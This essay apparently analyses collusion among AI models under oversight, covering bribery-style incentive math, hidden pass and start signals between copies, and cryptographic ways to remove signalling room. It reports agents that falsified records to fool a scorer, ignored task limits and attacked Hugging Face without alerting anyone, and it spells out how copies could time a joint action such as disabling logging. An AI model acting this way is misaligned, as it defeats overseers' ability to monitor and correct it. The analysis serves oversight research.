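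Colluders must also keep their promises without a court to enforce them. Laffont admits that these models mostly assume enforceable side deals as a shortcut, and that only a theory of reputation over time could fully justify the assumption. Tirole argues that long relationships make secret deals easier to sustain. He thinks this helps explain why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

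Starting each review with a fresh copy of the model removes any memory of past favours, but it differs from rotating reviewers because the new copy has the same dispositions as the old one. If those dispositions made the old copy lenient, the new copy will be lenient too.

### What could replace a bribe

The prover usually has no money to offer, and the reviewer has nothing to spend it on. Tirole expected hidden rewards between people to be mostly non-monetary too. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a French state tobacco company mostly sided with their workers and were a poor source of information about their workshops.

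A shared aim is the simplest substitute for an enforceable deal. If both models want a defective parser to ship, the reviewer has its own reason to approve it. The prover doesn't need to offer anything in return, and neither model has to rely on the other's promise, so most of the obstacles to collusion that economists study disappear.

The overseers can still try to make reporting worth more. Let B be the value to the reviewer of getting the flawed parser shipped, R the reward for a confirmed report, and L the loss if the overseers discover that it approved a defect it had seen. Let q be the chance of discovery, and suppose discovery also undoes the benefit B. Approving is then the better choice only if

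(1 − q)B > R + qL.

With B = 10, L = 20 and a 20 percent chance of discovery, the left side is 8 and the right side is R + 4, so a reward above 4 is enough to make the reviewer better off reporting the defect. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, the reviewer should report it even without a reward. Overseers can raise q by mixing in flawed parsers of their own, provided the reviewer can't tell which ones they planted.

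But R and L have to be things the model cares about. A deployed reviewer earns no salary, and training rewards affect it mainly by shaping its dispositions before deployment. If training has made it want to report defects, the overseers may need no further incentive. But the company may be unable to offer a large enough reward if the reviewer shares a strong aim with the prover.

Copies of one model might also cooperate because they expect to make the same decision. Suppose two copies each choose whether to cooperate. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. A copy gets more points by refusing, whatever the other does. Let r be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice. A copy that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's can still prefer to cooperate, because it expects 3r points from cooperating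 and r + 5(1 − r) from refusing. Cooperating looks better if r is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality in 1983. Philosophers dispute whether it is sound, because neither copy's choice causes the other's.

The parser's review fits this pattern only loosely. The prover has already written the parser when the reviewer reads it, and the two copies have different instructions, so their choices may not match. A reviewer that cares only about the present review also gains nothing from helping a copy. The reasoning is stronger for a model that cares about results across many reviews, in some of which its copies are the provers. It can also favour the overseers, because a prover has no reason to signal if it expects its copy to report defects, as it would do itself in that role.

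Overseers can accidentally give the reviewer an incentive to collude. If training rewards a team of models whenever the team's code ships, the reviewer shares in the prover's gain from every approval, much as if the worker in Tirole's example had paid the engineer. Rewarding the models separately would avoid this, but it would also give them less reason to cooperate on the work the company wants.

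### Drexler's case for many different reviewers

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler argues that overseers can make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish systems far more intelligent than people. He proposes dividing work among many systems with different knowledge, aims and roles, and having some of them look for faults in what others produce. The table applies his list of conditions to the parser.

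| Collusion is harder if | With one prover and one reviewer | The company could |
|---|---|---|
| Many models must take part | Only two must | Add reviewers |
| One refusal defeats it | The reviewer alone can refuse | Let any reviewer block the release |
| The models differ in history and aims | They may be copies | Mix models and reward some for finding faults |
| Information has few routes | The reviewer reads everything the prover wrote | Show each reviewer only what it needs |
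| Each model makes a single decision | Drafts may go back and forth | Allow one submission and one verdict |
| The models know little about their shared situation | Both may know who is on the other side | Withhold details that the task doesn't need |

The second condition can have a large effect. Suppose each of ten reviewers would go along with the prover 80 percent of the time, and any one of them can block the parser. If they decide independently, all ten will go along only about 11 percent of the time. If they are copies with the same disposition, all ten could go along close to 80 percent of the time. Drexler accepts that overseers must sometimes treat several copies as one source of information.

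Giving every reviewer a veto means that more good parsers will be blocked. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5 percent of good parsers, ten independent reviewers will block about 40 percent of them. The company could reduce the problem by letting a reviewer block a release only with evidence that the engineers can test, such as a file that crashes the parser. But then a reviewer with a sound objection and no such evidence could not stop the release.

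Drexler points out that most of these conditions are attractive for ordinary reasons. Competing proposals improve quality, and independent critics catch mistakes. A company is more likely to adopt a safeguard that also helps it write better software.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, thinks Drexler's argument fails for systems much smarter than people. If 20 such systems can all do better by cooperating, he considers it hubris to think human designers can get them to betray one another. Each system could estimate how the others reason, then cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. People could not join this arrangement because they can't model the systems well enough to know which ones would keep to it.

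Rival systems could still collude. Suppose two systems each want sole control of a resource that is worth 1 to whichever gets it, and each gets 0 if people shut both down. If they work together to avoid the shutdown and then toss a coin for the resource, each can expect 0.5 instead of 0. They would have no motive to cooperate only if their aims were almost exactly opposed, and Yudkowsky doubts that developers can set a model's aims that precisely.

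Drexler answers that his claim is about what designers can achieve, so one badly arranged group of colluding systems does not refute it. A critic would have to show that collusion defeats every arrangement, or nearly every one. This is logically correct, but the parser's overseers also need to know whether their own arrangement is safe.

The two also have different systems in mind. Drexler imagines systems that answer particular questions, with limited information and no lasting goals of their own, while Yudkowsky imagines agents whose goals extend far beyond any one task. Yudkowsky accepts that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but he doubts they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones. He would also prefer a single AI restricted to a narrow engineering problem over a group of AIs that watch one another for deception, because the watchers have to think about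 deception all the time.

Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies less to the review of one file parser than to the use of superhuman systems to protect the world. A reviewer that catches some defects is worth having even if a much more capable successor would collude. The dispute is still a reason not to assume that an arrangement that works today will keep working as the models improve.

David Dalrymple, who works on mathematical guarantees for AI and writes as davidad, partly agrees with both Drexler and Yudkowsky. He finds Drexler convincing about large groups of systems, if someone designs them carefully. For two players with few restrictions, as in a debate between two AIs, he sides with Yudkowsky and thinks the chance of collusion probably approaches 1 as the players become superintelligent. The parser's prover and single reviewer are closer to the two-player case, but the company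 can add restrictions that Dalrymple's case lacks by limiting what each one sees and says.

### What it is worth to keep two provers apart

Complexity theory gives a precise example of why independence matters. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing time asks a prover questions, some of them random, and decides whether to accept a claim. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. *Multi-prover interactive proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) introduced a version with two untrusted provers that cannot communicate with each other.

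Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, compare the provers to two suspects in a bank robbery. Innocent suspects can make a stronger case when the police question them separately, because their stories then support each other.

A single prover can convince the checker of any true claim in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that two isolated provers can convince it of any true claim in NEXP, where proofs may be exponentially long and so too long for the checker to read. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger. If the two provers can talk freely while they answer, they are effectively one prover, and the checker can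 rely on them only for claims in PSPACE.

The extra power comes from a simple cross-check. The provers claim to know an enormous written proof, and the checker tests it as follows:

1. It asks the first prover for the contents of several places in the proof and tests whether the answers fit together.
2. It picks one of those places at random and asks the second prover what is written there.
3. It rejects the claim if the test fails or the two answers differ.

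A single lying prover could adapt each answer to the questions it had already heard. The second prover hears only one question and doesn't know what else the checker asked, so its answer can't depend on the other questions. If the first prover changes its answers to pass the test, it will contradict the second prover on at least one question. With 100 questions, the checker has at least a 1 percent chance of sending that question to the second prover and catching the contradiction. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of never catching one is at most about 1 in 23,000.

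The provers may agree on any strategy beforehand, including a complete false proof that both recite. Their answers would then match, so separating them would not be enough to expose them. But any fixed text that "proves" a false claim has inconsistencies, and the checker's test is very likely to find them.

This limits what the overseers can learn by questioning two reviewers separately. If both say that the parser is fit to ship, they may be honest, share a blind spot, or have decided to protect the prover. Questions whose answers the engineers can test are more useful. The engineers could ask one reviewer how much memory the parser requests for each of 100 files, ask another about one of those files, and run the parser on some of the files. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this will expose a bad parser, because the overseers have no test that every flawed parser is likely to fail.

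The mathematics also shows that isolation is hard to achieve. Babai and colleagues note that the timing of a message could carry information, and that a schedule fixed in advance would prevent this. *Zero-Knowledge Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* points out that the checker can pass information between provers if its questions to one depend on the other's answers. It concludes that forbidding the provers to talk is not enough, and presents checkers that cannot pass messages between them. Engineers who paste one reviewer's report into another's prompt create the same problem.

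The cross-check still works if the provers talk between rounds, as long as they cannot talk during one. Running many rounds at once is riskier. Fortnow and colleagues assumed in an earlier version of their paper that simultaneous rounds would behave independently, but later found that this was false. A hundred questions in one prompt may therefore give less protection than the same questions in separate sessions.

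The parser's prover and reviewer cannot be isolated in this sense, because the reviewer has to read what the prover wrote. Two reviewers can be isolated from each other if each starts from a fresh copy and neither sees the other's report. Both would still receive the same signal from the prover, so isolating them makes it harder for them to coordinate their answers but does not stop either one from approving.

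### Evidence on whether models go along

*Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews* found that most models tested in a simulation would exploit an incentive to get sabotaged code past review, and that some tended to choose fellow saboteurs as reviewers. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) showed that badly specified training rewards can lead models to hide messages from their overseers even when nobody intended it. The researchers created the incentive in both cases, so the results are better evidence that models can respond to an incentive to collude than that they often have such an incentive.

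In a less artificial case, a large group of OpenAI agents coordinated through a message board. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined transcripts from these agents. The agents had set up something like a governing body, with rules and assigned tasks, and had altered records of their actions, apparently to fool an automatic scorer. But METR and Redwood found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to avoid detection by people. This suggests that models may cooperate extensively, and even falsify records, to get a better score without any wider hostility to their overseers.

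However, an AI model related to the agents searched the logs for such signs, and one commentator observed that it had read many of the agents' actions sympathetically, on the grounds that they had permission from the board. If the model was too lenient, the finding that the agents seldom tried to evade people may be too reassuring. The model may simply have shared the agents' view of what counted as permission, which isn't collusion, but such leniency would still help a prover whose excuses a related reviewer found reasonable.

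To measure willingness more directly, overseers would need to separate what a reviewer notices from what it reports. They could give a reviewer 100 flawed parsers, ask it only to find files that crash them, and keep the parsers it manages to crash. They could then ask fresh copies of the reviewer to review those parsers as usual, telling some that a related model wrote the code and others that an unrelated model did. Suppose the reviewer crashed 80 parsers, and the copies reported flaws in 50 of them when told the author was a related model but in 75 when told it was an unrelated one. Lack of skill could not explain that difference, but it could still arise without any signal if the copies favoured the related model or believed that it writes better code and needs less scrutiny.

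## Signals that tell several models when to act

A start signal can have many receivers and call for an action that has nothing to do with the parser. Suppose 20 copies of one model maintain software at 20 companies that all use the parser, and the copies plan to switch off security logging. They have to do it on the same day, because otherwise the first company to notice would warn the others. The prover puts a start signal in a new version of the parser, and each copy reads the source before installing that version.

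Misreading a start signal is riskier for the models than misreading a pass signal. A copy that wrongly sees a start signal switches off logging when no other copy does, and its engineers may then investigate all the other copies. A reviewer that wrongly sees a pass signal approves one more flawed parser, which looks like an ordinary mistake. Each copy therefore has reason to wait for a start signal unless it expects the others to act, and the others have the same reason to wait for it.

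A leak also becomes more likely as more models receive the signal. If 20 models each had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be 64 percent. If the models were copies with the same disposition, that chance could be much closer to 5 percent.

### What a public announcement adds

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe what members of a group can know about one another's knowledge. Let Eφ mean that everyone in the group knows the fact φ, E²φ that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fact is common knowledge, written Cφ, if this holds at every level:

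Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and …

A puzzle about muddy children illustrates the difference. In the two-child version, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they are. Both say no the first time. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, known he was muddy, and said yes. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes the second time.

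Before the announcement, both children knew that at least one of them was muddy, but Alice couldn't be sure that Bob knew it, since she might have been clean. If the father had told each child privately, without the other noticing, neither could have solved the puzzle.

### The coordinated attack problem

Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless certain that the other will too.

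1. General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. A doesn't know whether it will arrive, so A can't yet attack.
2. General B receives it and sends the messenger back with a confirmation. B knows that A is waiting for this confirmation, so B can't attack without knowing that it arrived.
3. A receives the confirmation and has to confirm that. Now A is unsure whether the latest message arrived.

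No number of delivered messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. Suppose some number were enough, and take the smallest. It must be at least one, because with no messages the generals have no plan. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals never attack separately, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. One fewer message would therefore have been enough, which is a contradiction.

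Halpern and Moses prove that any method that guarantees a joint attack requires the attack to be common knowledge when it happens. Each delivered message adds only one level of "knows that". They also prove that when communication is unreliable, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have become so without any communication. Halpern's later paper *A computer scientist looks at game theory* concludes that no mechanism can guarantee a coordinated attack when communication is unreliable.

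The result holds only if the generals demand certainty. If each messenger gets through 90 percent of the time, A can send three and attack at dawn without waiting for an answer, and there is a 99.9 percent chance that B will have the order. Halpern and Moses agree that the generals can attack together with high probability when messages are reliable enough.

### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that coordination can fail even if the players will accept some risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through a version with two players, Lizzi and Joanna. There is a 51 percent chance that the situation is bad for joint action and a 49 percent chance that it is good, and only Lizzi can see which it is.

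If the situation is good, Lizzi's computer emails Joanna's. Joanna's computer automatically confirms, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message gets lost. Each player sees how many messages her own computer sent. Suppose each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost. If both players act in a good situation, each gains 2. A player who acts alone or in a bad situation loses 4, and a player who waits gains nothing.

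1. If the situation is bad, Lizzi knows it and waits.
2. If Joanna has received nothing, either the situation is bad (51 percent) or it is good and the first message got lost (0.49 percent). The situation is about 99 percent likely to be bad, so she waits.
3. Suppose Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message got lost (1 percent) or it arrived and Joanna's reply got lost (0.99 percent). The first explanation is slightly more likely, at 50.25 percent, and it means that Joanna is waiting. Even if Joanna would act in the other case, Lizzi can expect to lose about 1 by acting, so she waits.
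4. Suppose Joanna's computer has sent one reply and heard nothing more. Her reply probably got lost, which would leave Lizzi in the position described in step 3. Joanna therefore waits too.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. Each player may know that the situation is good, know that the other knows, and so on through 20 levels, and still never act. If it were common knowledge that the situation was good, both could act and neither would have a reason to change her mind.

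The trap depends on the payoffs. The odds are nearly even at each step, so acting is a bad bet only if the loss from acting alone is larger than the gain from acting together. With a gain of 5 instead of 2, Lizzi could expect to come out about 0.5 ahead in step 3 if Joanna acted on the first message. The 20 copies are probably in the harder position, since one that acts alone could expose them all.

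The automatic replies also affect whether Lizzi acts. If her computer sent one message and Joanna's computer were not set up to reply, Lizzi would be 99 percent sure that the message had arrived. She would then gain 1.94 on average by acting, as long as Joanna acted on receiving the message. In the original game, Lizzi is discouraged when a reply she had reason to expect doesn't arrive. A start signal in a published parser requires no reply, so it avoids this problem.

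*Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. Something similar could happen if some copies read one of the prover's parsers, others read a second, and only a few read both.

### Is a published artifact a public announcement?

A parser on a public website is more like the father's announcement than a general's messenger, because every copy can read the same source and can tell that the others can too, though not whether they have done so. One company may not have updated the parser, and another may give its copy only the compiled program, without the comments or the proof.

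Each copy also has to believe that the others would interpret the feature the same way. The father spoke a language that both children understood. Halpern and Moses describe two ways a group can gain common knowledge. Its members can witness the same event together, or they can belong to a community that already shares the knowledge, as licensed drivers all know what a red light means. Publication can at best provide the shared event, so the meaning of a hidden signal has to come from somewhere else, such as training or earlier contact.

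Copies of one model may form such a community. Halpern and Moses compare community membership to the information that machines in a computer network already have when they join. A copy that treats a feature as a start signal has some reason to expect that others with the same weights will too. That reason is weaker if the copies have different instructions or have been reading different code.

The copies must also agree on when to act. Halpern and Moses imagine a message that arrives either immediately or after a fixed delay. The sender has to wait out the delay before knowing that the message has arrived. The receiver doesn't know when the message was sent, so it has to wait another delay to be sure that the sender knows, and each further level of knowledge takes one more delay. The two therefore never reach common knowledge, even though the message is certain to arrive.

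A shared clock and a dated message can tell each copy of a model when the others have seen a signal. Suppose all 20 copies read every new release within a week, and this is common knowledge among them. If their convention is to act ten days after the release date, every copy will know by that day that the others have seen the release. If the prover had to specify the day in its signal, choosing one day in a year would take about 8.5 bits instead of one.

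### Twenty receivers

Most joint actions don't require strict common knowledge. *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020) explains a weaker condition, common belief, which replaces "everyone knows" at each level with "everyone believes with probability at least p". If p is high, players behave approximately as they would with common knowledge. A long but finite chain of certain knowledge, like the one in the electronic mail game, doesn't have this effect.

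An action may also succeed when only some of the copies take part. Suppose each of the 20 copies has a 0.9 probability of recognising the start signal, independently of the others, and acts if it does. The chance that all 20 act is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, but the chance that at least 15 act is about 99 percent.

| Chance that each copy recognises the signal | All 20 act | At least 15 act |
|---|---|---|
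| 95% | 36% | More than 99.9% |
| 90% | 12% | 99% |
| 80% | 1% | 80% |
| 70% | Less than 0.1% | 42% |

Independence is a strong assumption for copies of one model. If their responses are perfectly correlated instead, either all 20 recognise the signal or none do. With a recognition rate of 90 percent, the chance that all 20 act and the chance that at least 15 act are then both 90 percent. Compared with independence, similarity therefore makes actions that need every copy much more likely to succeed, and actions that can succeed without a few copies slightly less likely to.

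The table also assumes that every copy that recognises the signal is willing to act on it. If the action needs 15 of the 20 copies, a copy that recognises the signal needs at least 14 of the other 19 to act too. If each copy independently has a 90 percent chance of recognising the signal, the chance that enough others act is about 99 percent, so the copy could accept a loss from failure about 100 times as large as the gain from success.

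But the copy may have no good reason to believe the 90 percent figure, since nobody has used the signal before. Suppose it initially thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 90 or 50 percent. Its own recognition of the signal is some evidence for the higher rate, but it should still put the chance of success at only about 65 percent. Acting is then worthwhile only if the loss from failure is less than about twice the gain from success. Uncertainty about how others will read a signal can therefore deter the copies from acting even when nearly all of them would read it correctly.

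### False starts

While the copies wait for the real signal, they may read thousands of artifacts that don't contain it. Suppose 20 copies each read 1,000 of these artifacts, and each copy wrongly sees a start signal in one artifact in 1,000, independently of the others. Together they will make about 20 such mistakes. Fifteen copies would almost never make the same mistake about the same artifact, so the full action wouldn't begin by accident. But the overseers would have about 20 strange incidents to investigate.

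An honest prover could also produce the agreed feature by chance. The copies would then react together, because they would all be reading the same feature correctly. If the feature appears by chance in a fraction f of honest artifacts, the probability of at least one accidental appearance among N artifacts is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

If a feature appears by chance in 1 in 100,000 artifacts, the probability that it appears by chance at least once in 100,000 artifacts is about 63 percent. To keep this risk below 1 percent, the feature would have to appear by chance in fewer than about 1 in 10 million artifacts.

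The prover can use such a rare feature because it may need to send the start signal only once, which is too seldom for overseers to find it by counting. It is harder to find a feature this rare that 20 copies would still recognize as a signal without a key. A particular combination of ordinary names and proof steps could be rare enough without looking odd, but the copies would have no reason to pick it out.

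### Would a date do just as well?

Models that only need to agree on when to act could use the calendar, without sending any messages. As Halpern and Moses note, if everyone has access to the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. A major news event could work similarly. The coordinated attack result does not apply to models that already share a plan for a certain date, because it assumes that the generals start without one.

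This objection is largely right. A search of every parser for start signals would not find a plan to act on 1 January. Whether the signal is a date or a mark in a parser, coordination also depends mostly on the shared plan, since the copies would not act on a mark unless they already associated it with an action. A deployed model may not know today's date unless its instructions or tools provide it, but most maintenance agents could easily look it up.

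A signal in an artifact improves on a date chosen in advance only if the prover knows something that the other models don't. Suppose the action can succeed only while a central monitoring system is down, which happens on 1 day in 50, and only the prover can see when it is down. A date chosen in advance has a 2 percent chance of falling on such a day. A signal from the prover could do much better if the system stayed down long enough for the other models to read the new release. The lanterns in Lewis's example were useful for the same reason, since the man in the tower could see which way the British were coming and Revere could not.

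If all the copies could see the monitoring system, they could agree to act when it went down and would not need a signal from the prover. Start signals are therefore most worrying when the prover can see more than the models that read its code.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of the OpenAI agents that METR and Redwood studied attacked Hugging Face together without any instruction from people. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly because they hoped to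 learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The agents had not agreed on a starting time. On 11 July one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds of agents left other projects to take part. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined quickly.

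The agents were in a much easier situation than the generals because they could ask questions, see that others had joined, and help even if they arrived late. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, giving "peers doing it" as one of its reasons.

The incident offers some evidence that similar models can interpret one another easily. Agents often seemed to understand very short messages immediately, even when the messages appeared to lack essential context. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have shared that context because they were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal model. However, the messages were mostly compressed English, so this is weak evidence of whether the agents could have interpreted an odd proof step.

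The agents used words such as HOLD, GO and VETO to manage shared work, but they still had trouble coordinating. In one case the agent responsible for a file disappeared, and a teammate announced a countdown before replacing it. Nobody objected, and the missing agent accepted the change when it returned. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto on a riskier plan and went ahead when none came. Like General A, it could not tell from silence whether anyone had received the message. Other agents ignored holds or complained that someone had overwritten their work.

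In one project, agents set up automatic alerts to detect the scorer, and false alarms were common. Several agents set off their own alerts by accident and had to apologise to the board. Another agent predicted a wave of system resets and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but no resets came at the predicted time.

Anyone could post on the board under any name. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted response. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures, especially to messages telling other agents to go or hold. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board contained 429 signed messages, less than 1 percent of its ordinary messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A start signal without a key can be faked in the same way as an unsigned post.

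The agents wrote openly to one another, so the incident is not an example of a hidden start signal. The board also played no part in reviewing proofs or verified programs. The agents seldom tried to evade people, but they often thought about how to get past automated security checks. People could also see this kind of traffic. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June that responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

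The incident is better evidence about whether any of the receivers would warn people. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting anyone, and none that actually alerted anyone. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. The search may have missed cases, and agents with an easy way to contact a person might have behaved differently. But the result is a reason to doubt that a start signal would leak just because many models received it.

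## Removing the prover's freedom to choose among valid artifacts

A prover can send a hidden signal only if it can choose between artifacts that a reader can tell apart. If overseers remove that choice, they don't have to recognise the signal, which they may never find and can't count on a model to report.

### A proof that nobody reads

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the strictest version of this idea in a dialogue about a "provability oracle". People choose a theorem in advance, and an isolated AI tries to prove it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. A simple verifier checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier, and nobody sees the proof.

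The AI can still get a 0 for a provable theorem by withholding the proof, though it can't get a 1 for a theorem that has no proof. This choice can convey up to one bit per theorem, or 20 bits for 20 theorems.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, show why such small amounts can matter. They study an AI that may only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. Suppose people trust no message longer than five bits but need a ten-bit answer, so they ask two such AIs for five bits each. This isn't a problem if they can verify the first half before they run the second AI. Otherwise, the two AIs could each give a harmless half of a harmful message.

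The sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue accepts that the oracle might be safe but objects that it is useless. Knowing that a theorem has a proof rarely changes what anyone does, and the hard part of the research he has in mind is deciding which theorems to prove. If the AI could also suggest theorems, it would regain a rich channel for influencing people. Because the oracle reports only whether a proof exists, mathematicians would also lose the argument and any reusable lemmas.

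For the file parser, the oracle's answer could only show that a correct parser exists, which the engineers presumably already believed. They need the parser itself, because its code has to run on their customers' files. The design still works for the proof. If the engineers write the parser themselves, the prover only has to prove that it meets the specification, and they can delete the proof after the check. This removes all three layers of choice in the proof (surface, structure and substance) and leaves the prover no choices in the code. But the engineers then have to do much of the work they wanted the AI for, and they need a new proof whenever they change the code.

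### Preventing messages that nobody could detect

Cryptographers faced a similar problem in card games played over a network without a dealer. Players can replace the dealer with encrypted messages, but secure encryption needs random numbers, and two cheating players can choose theirs to reveal their hands to each other.

Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, start from two facts that seem to rule out any remedy. Nobody can detect a well-hidden message in communication that contains enough randomness, and no secure protocol can do without randomness. Their solution is to prevent the messages instead of detecting them. Once the game begins, a player who has decided on a move has only one acceptable way to announce it, and any departure stops the game. The protocol works like this:

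1. Before the deal, the players create keys and commit to the random numbers they will need, which means locking them in without revealing them. Cheats can hide messages at this stage, but nobody has seen a card, so they can't say anything that they couldn't have said before they sat down.
2. Each player puts a contribution to every other player's secrets in a sealed envelope on the table. Nobody opens an envelope until all of them are there. One honest player's contribution is enough to stop a cheat's accomplice from knowing the cheat's secret key.
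3. During the game, all messages are public, and each one follows from the player's move and the committed numbers. The player attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the message is correct without revealing the hand. The other players will accept only one such proof.

The envelopes are essential because an accomplice who knew the cheat's key could read hidden information out of the zero-knowledge proofs. Lepinski and colleagues prove four theorems about what such a protocol requires:

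- It exists for every finite game in which all actions are public, provided that trapdoor permutations exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret.
- Some of these games have no such protocol if the players use public messages alone, without envelopes.
- Some games with no finite limit have no such protocol even with envelopes. In a finite game, a cheat's moves can reveal only a fixed number of bits of the secret key, which is too few to be useful.
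- Some finite games with private actions have no such protocol either.

Ordinary poker has a collusion-free protocol because everyone sees which cards a player exchanges. No such protocol exists if the other players learn only how many cards the player exchanged.

Cheats in poker can signal through their bets, and a protocol that prevented this would prevent the game. They can also signal by coughing or varying the timing of their messages. In the parser example, the artifact itself is the prover's move, as a bet is a poker player's. A collusion-free protocol could ensure that the delivery of the files carried no extra information, but the prover would still make every choice about what the files contain.

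Settling the random numbers first does suggest an easy precaution. AI models usually pick their words partly at random, so the overseers could fix the random numbers before the prover sees the specification, then rerun the model to confirm that it writes the same files. The prover could no longer pass off a deliberate choice as chance. But if it always used a certain phrase when its parser had a defect, it would use that phrase in the rerun too. The rerun shows only that this prover would write the same artifact again, whereas in the card game every player who makes the same move with the same committed numbers has to send the same message.

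### Zero-knowledge proofs with only one possible transcript

*Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge*, by Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues, gives a method that doesn't need envelopes and so works over the internet. One of its examples is a server that runs a secret classifier for clients and proves that each answer came from that classifier. Malware on the server could leak the classifier a little at a time through the random choices in those proofs.

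In their method, the prover and the verifier each publish one message before the prover learns what it will have to prove. At least one of them must be honest at this stage, but both may cheat afterwards. An observer who reads the whole exchange, and cannot alter it, then accepts or rejects it. To test the method, imagine giving a cheating sender a random bit b to pass to an accomplice. The method is steganography-free if

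Pr(the observer accepts and the accomplice names b) ≤ 1/2 + a negligible amount.

The accomplice does no better than a coin toss because cheats cannot feasibly produce two different exchanges about the same statement that the observer would accept. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also prove that the honest preparation is necessary. If both sides cheat from the start, the method can work only for problems that the verifier could solve efficiently without a prover.

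The company could meet that condition by doing the reviewer's preparation itself. The uniqueness requirement is a much bigger obstacle. The guarantee applies to statements with a single witness, or piece of evidence that shows the statement is true. For example, a number has only one ordered list of prime factors. But every valid pair of parser and proof is a witness for the statement "this specification has a verified parser". Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that their definition extends to statements with k witnesses if it allows k different exchanges, but that leaves room for a hidden signal of up to log₂ k bits, and k has no limit for Lean proofs.

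### One canonical answer out of many

Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, deal directly with problems that have many correct answers. For each solvable problem x, they designate one canonical answer s(x). A proof is pseudo-deterministic if it meets two conditions:

- An honest prover can get the verifier to output s(x) with probability at least 2/3.
- Whatever a dishonest prover does, the verifier outputs either s(x) or nothing with probability at least 2/3.

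Repeating the procedure brings both probabilities close to 1.

The main example is graph isomorphism, the problem of matching the nodes of two graphs so that connected nodes stay connected. Suppose graph A joins four nodes in a square in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and graph B joins them in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. There are eight ways to match the two squares, so a prover free to pick any of them could send three bits.

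The verifier can remove that choice by reading each matching as a four-digit number that shows where nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4 of A go, and accepting only the smallest. Here the smallest is 1324. A smaller number would have to begin with 12, which is impossible because nodes 1 and 2 are connected in A but not in B.

When the graphs are large, the verifier can't tell by inspection whether two of them match, so it tests the prover's claim that they don't. It secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its node labels and asks the prover which one it picked. If the graphs differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they match, the prover has to guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The verifier can use this test to rule out every smaller matching by marking the nodes whose destinations are already settled.

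This probably won't work for proofs in general. Deciding whether a theorem has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete in standard formal systems, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose answers are easy to check. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if any NP-complete problem had a pseudo-deterministic proof with a fixed number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems, would collapse to its third level. Most complexity theorists doubt that it does. With many more rounds, the verifier could still confirm that an answer comes first in alphabetical order, but this requires an extremely powerful prover, which nobody has.

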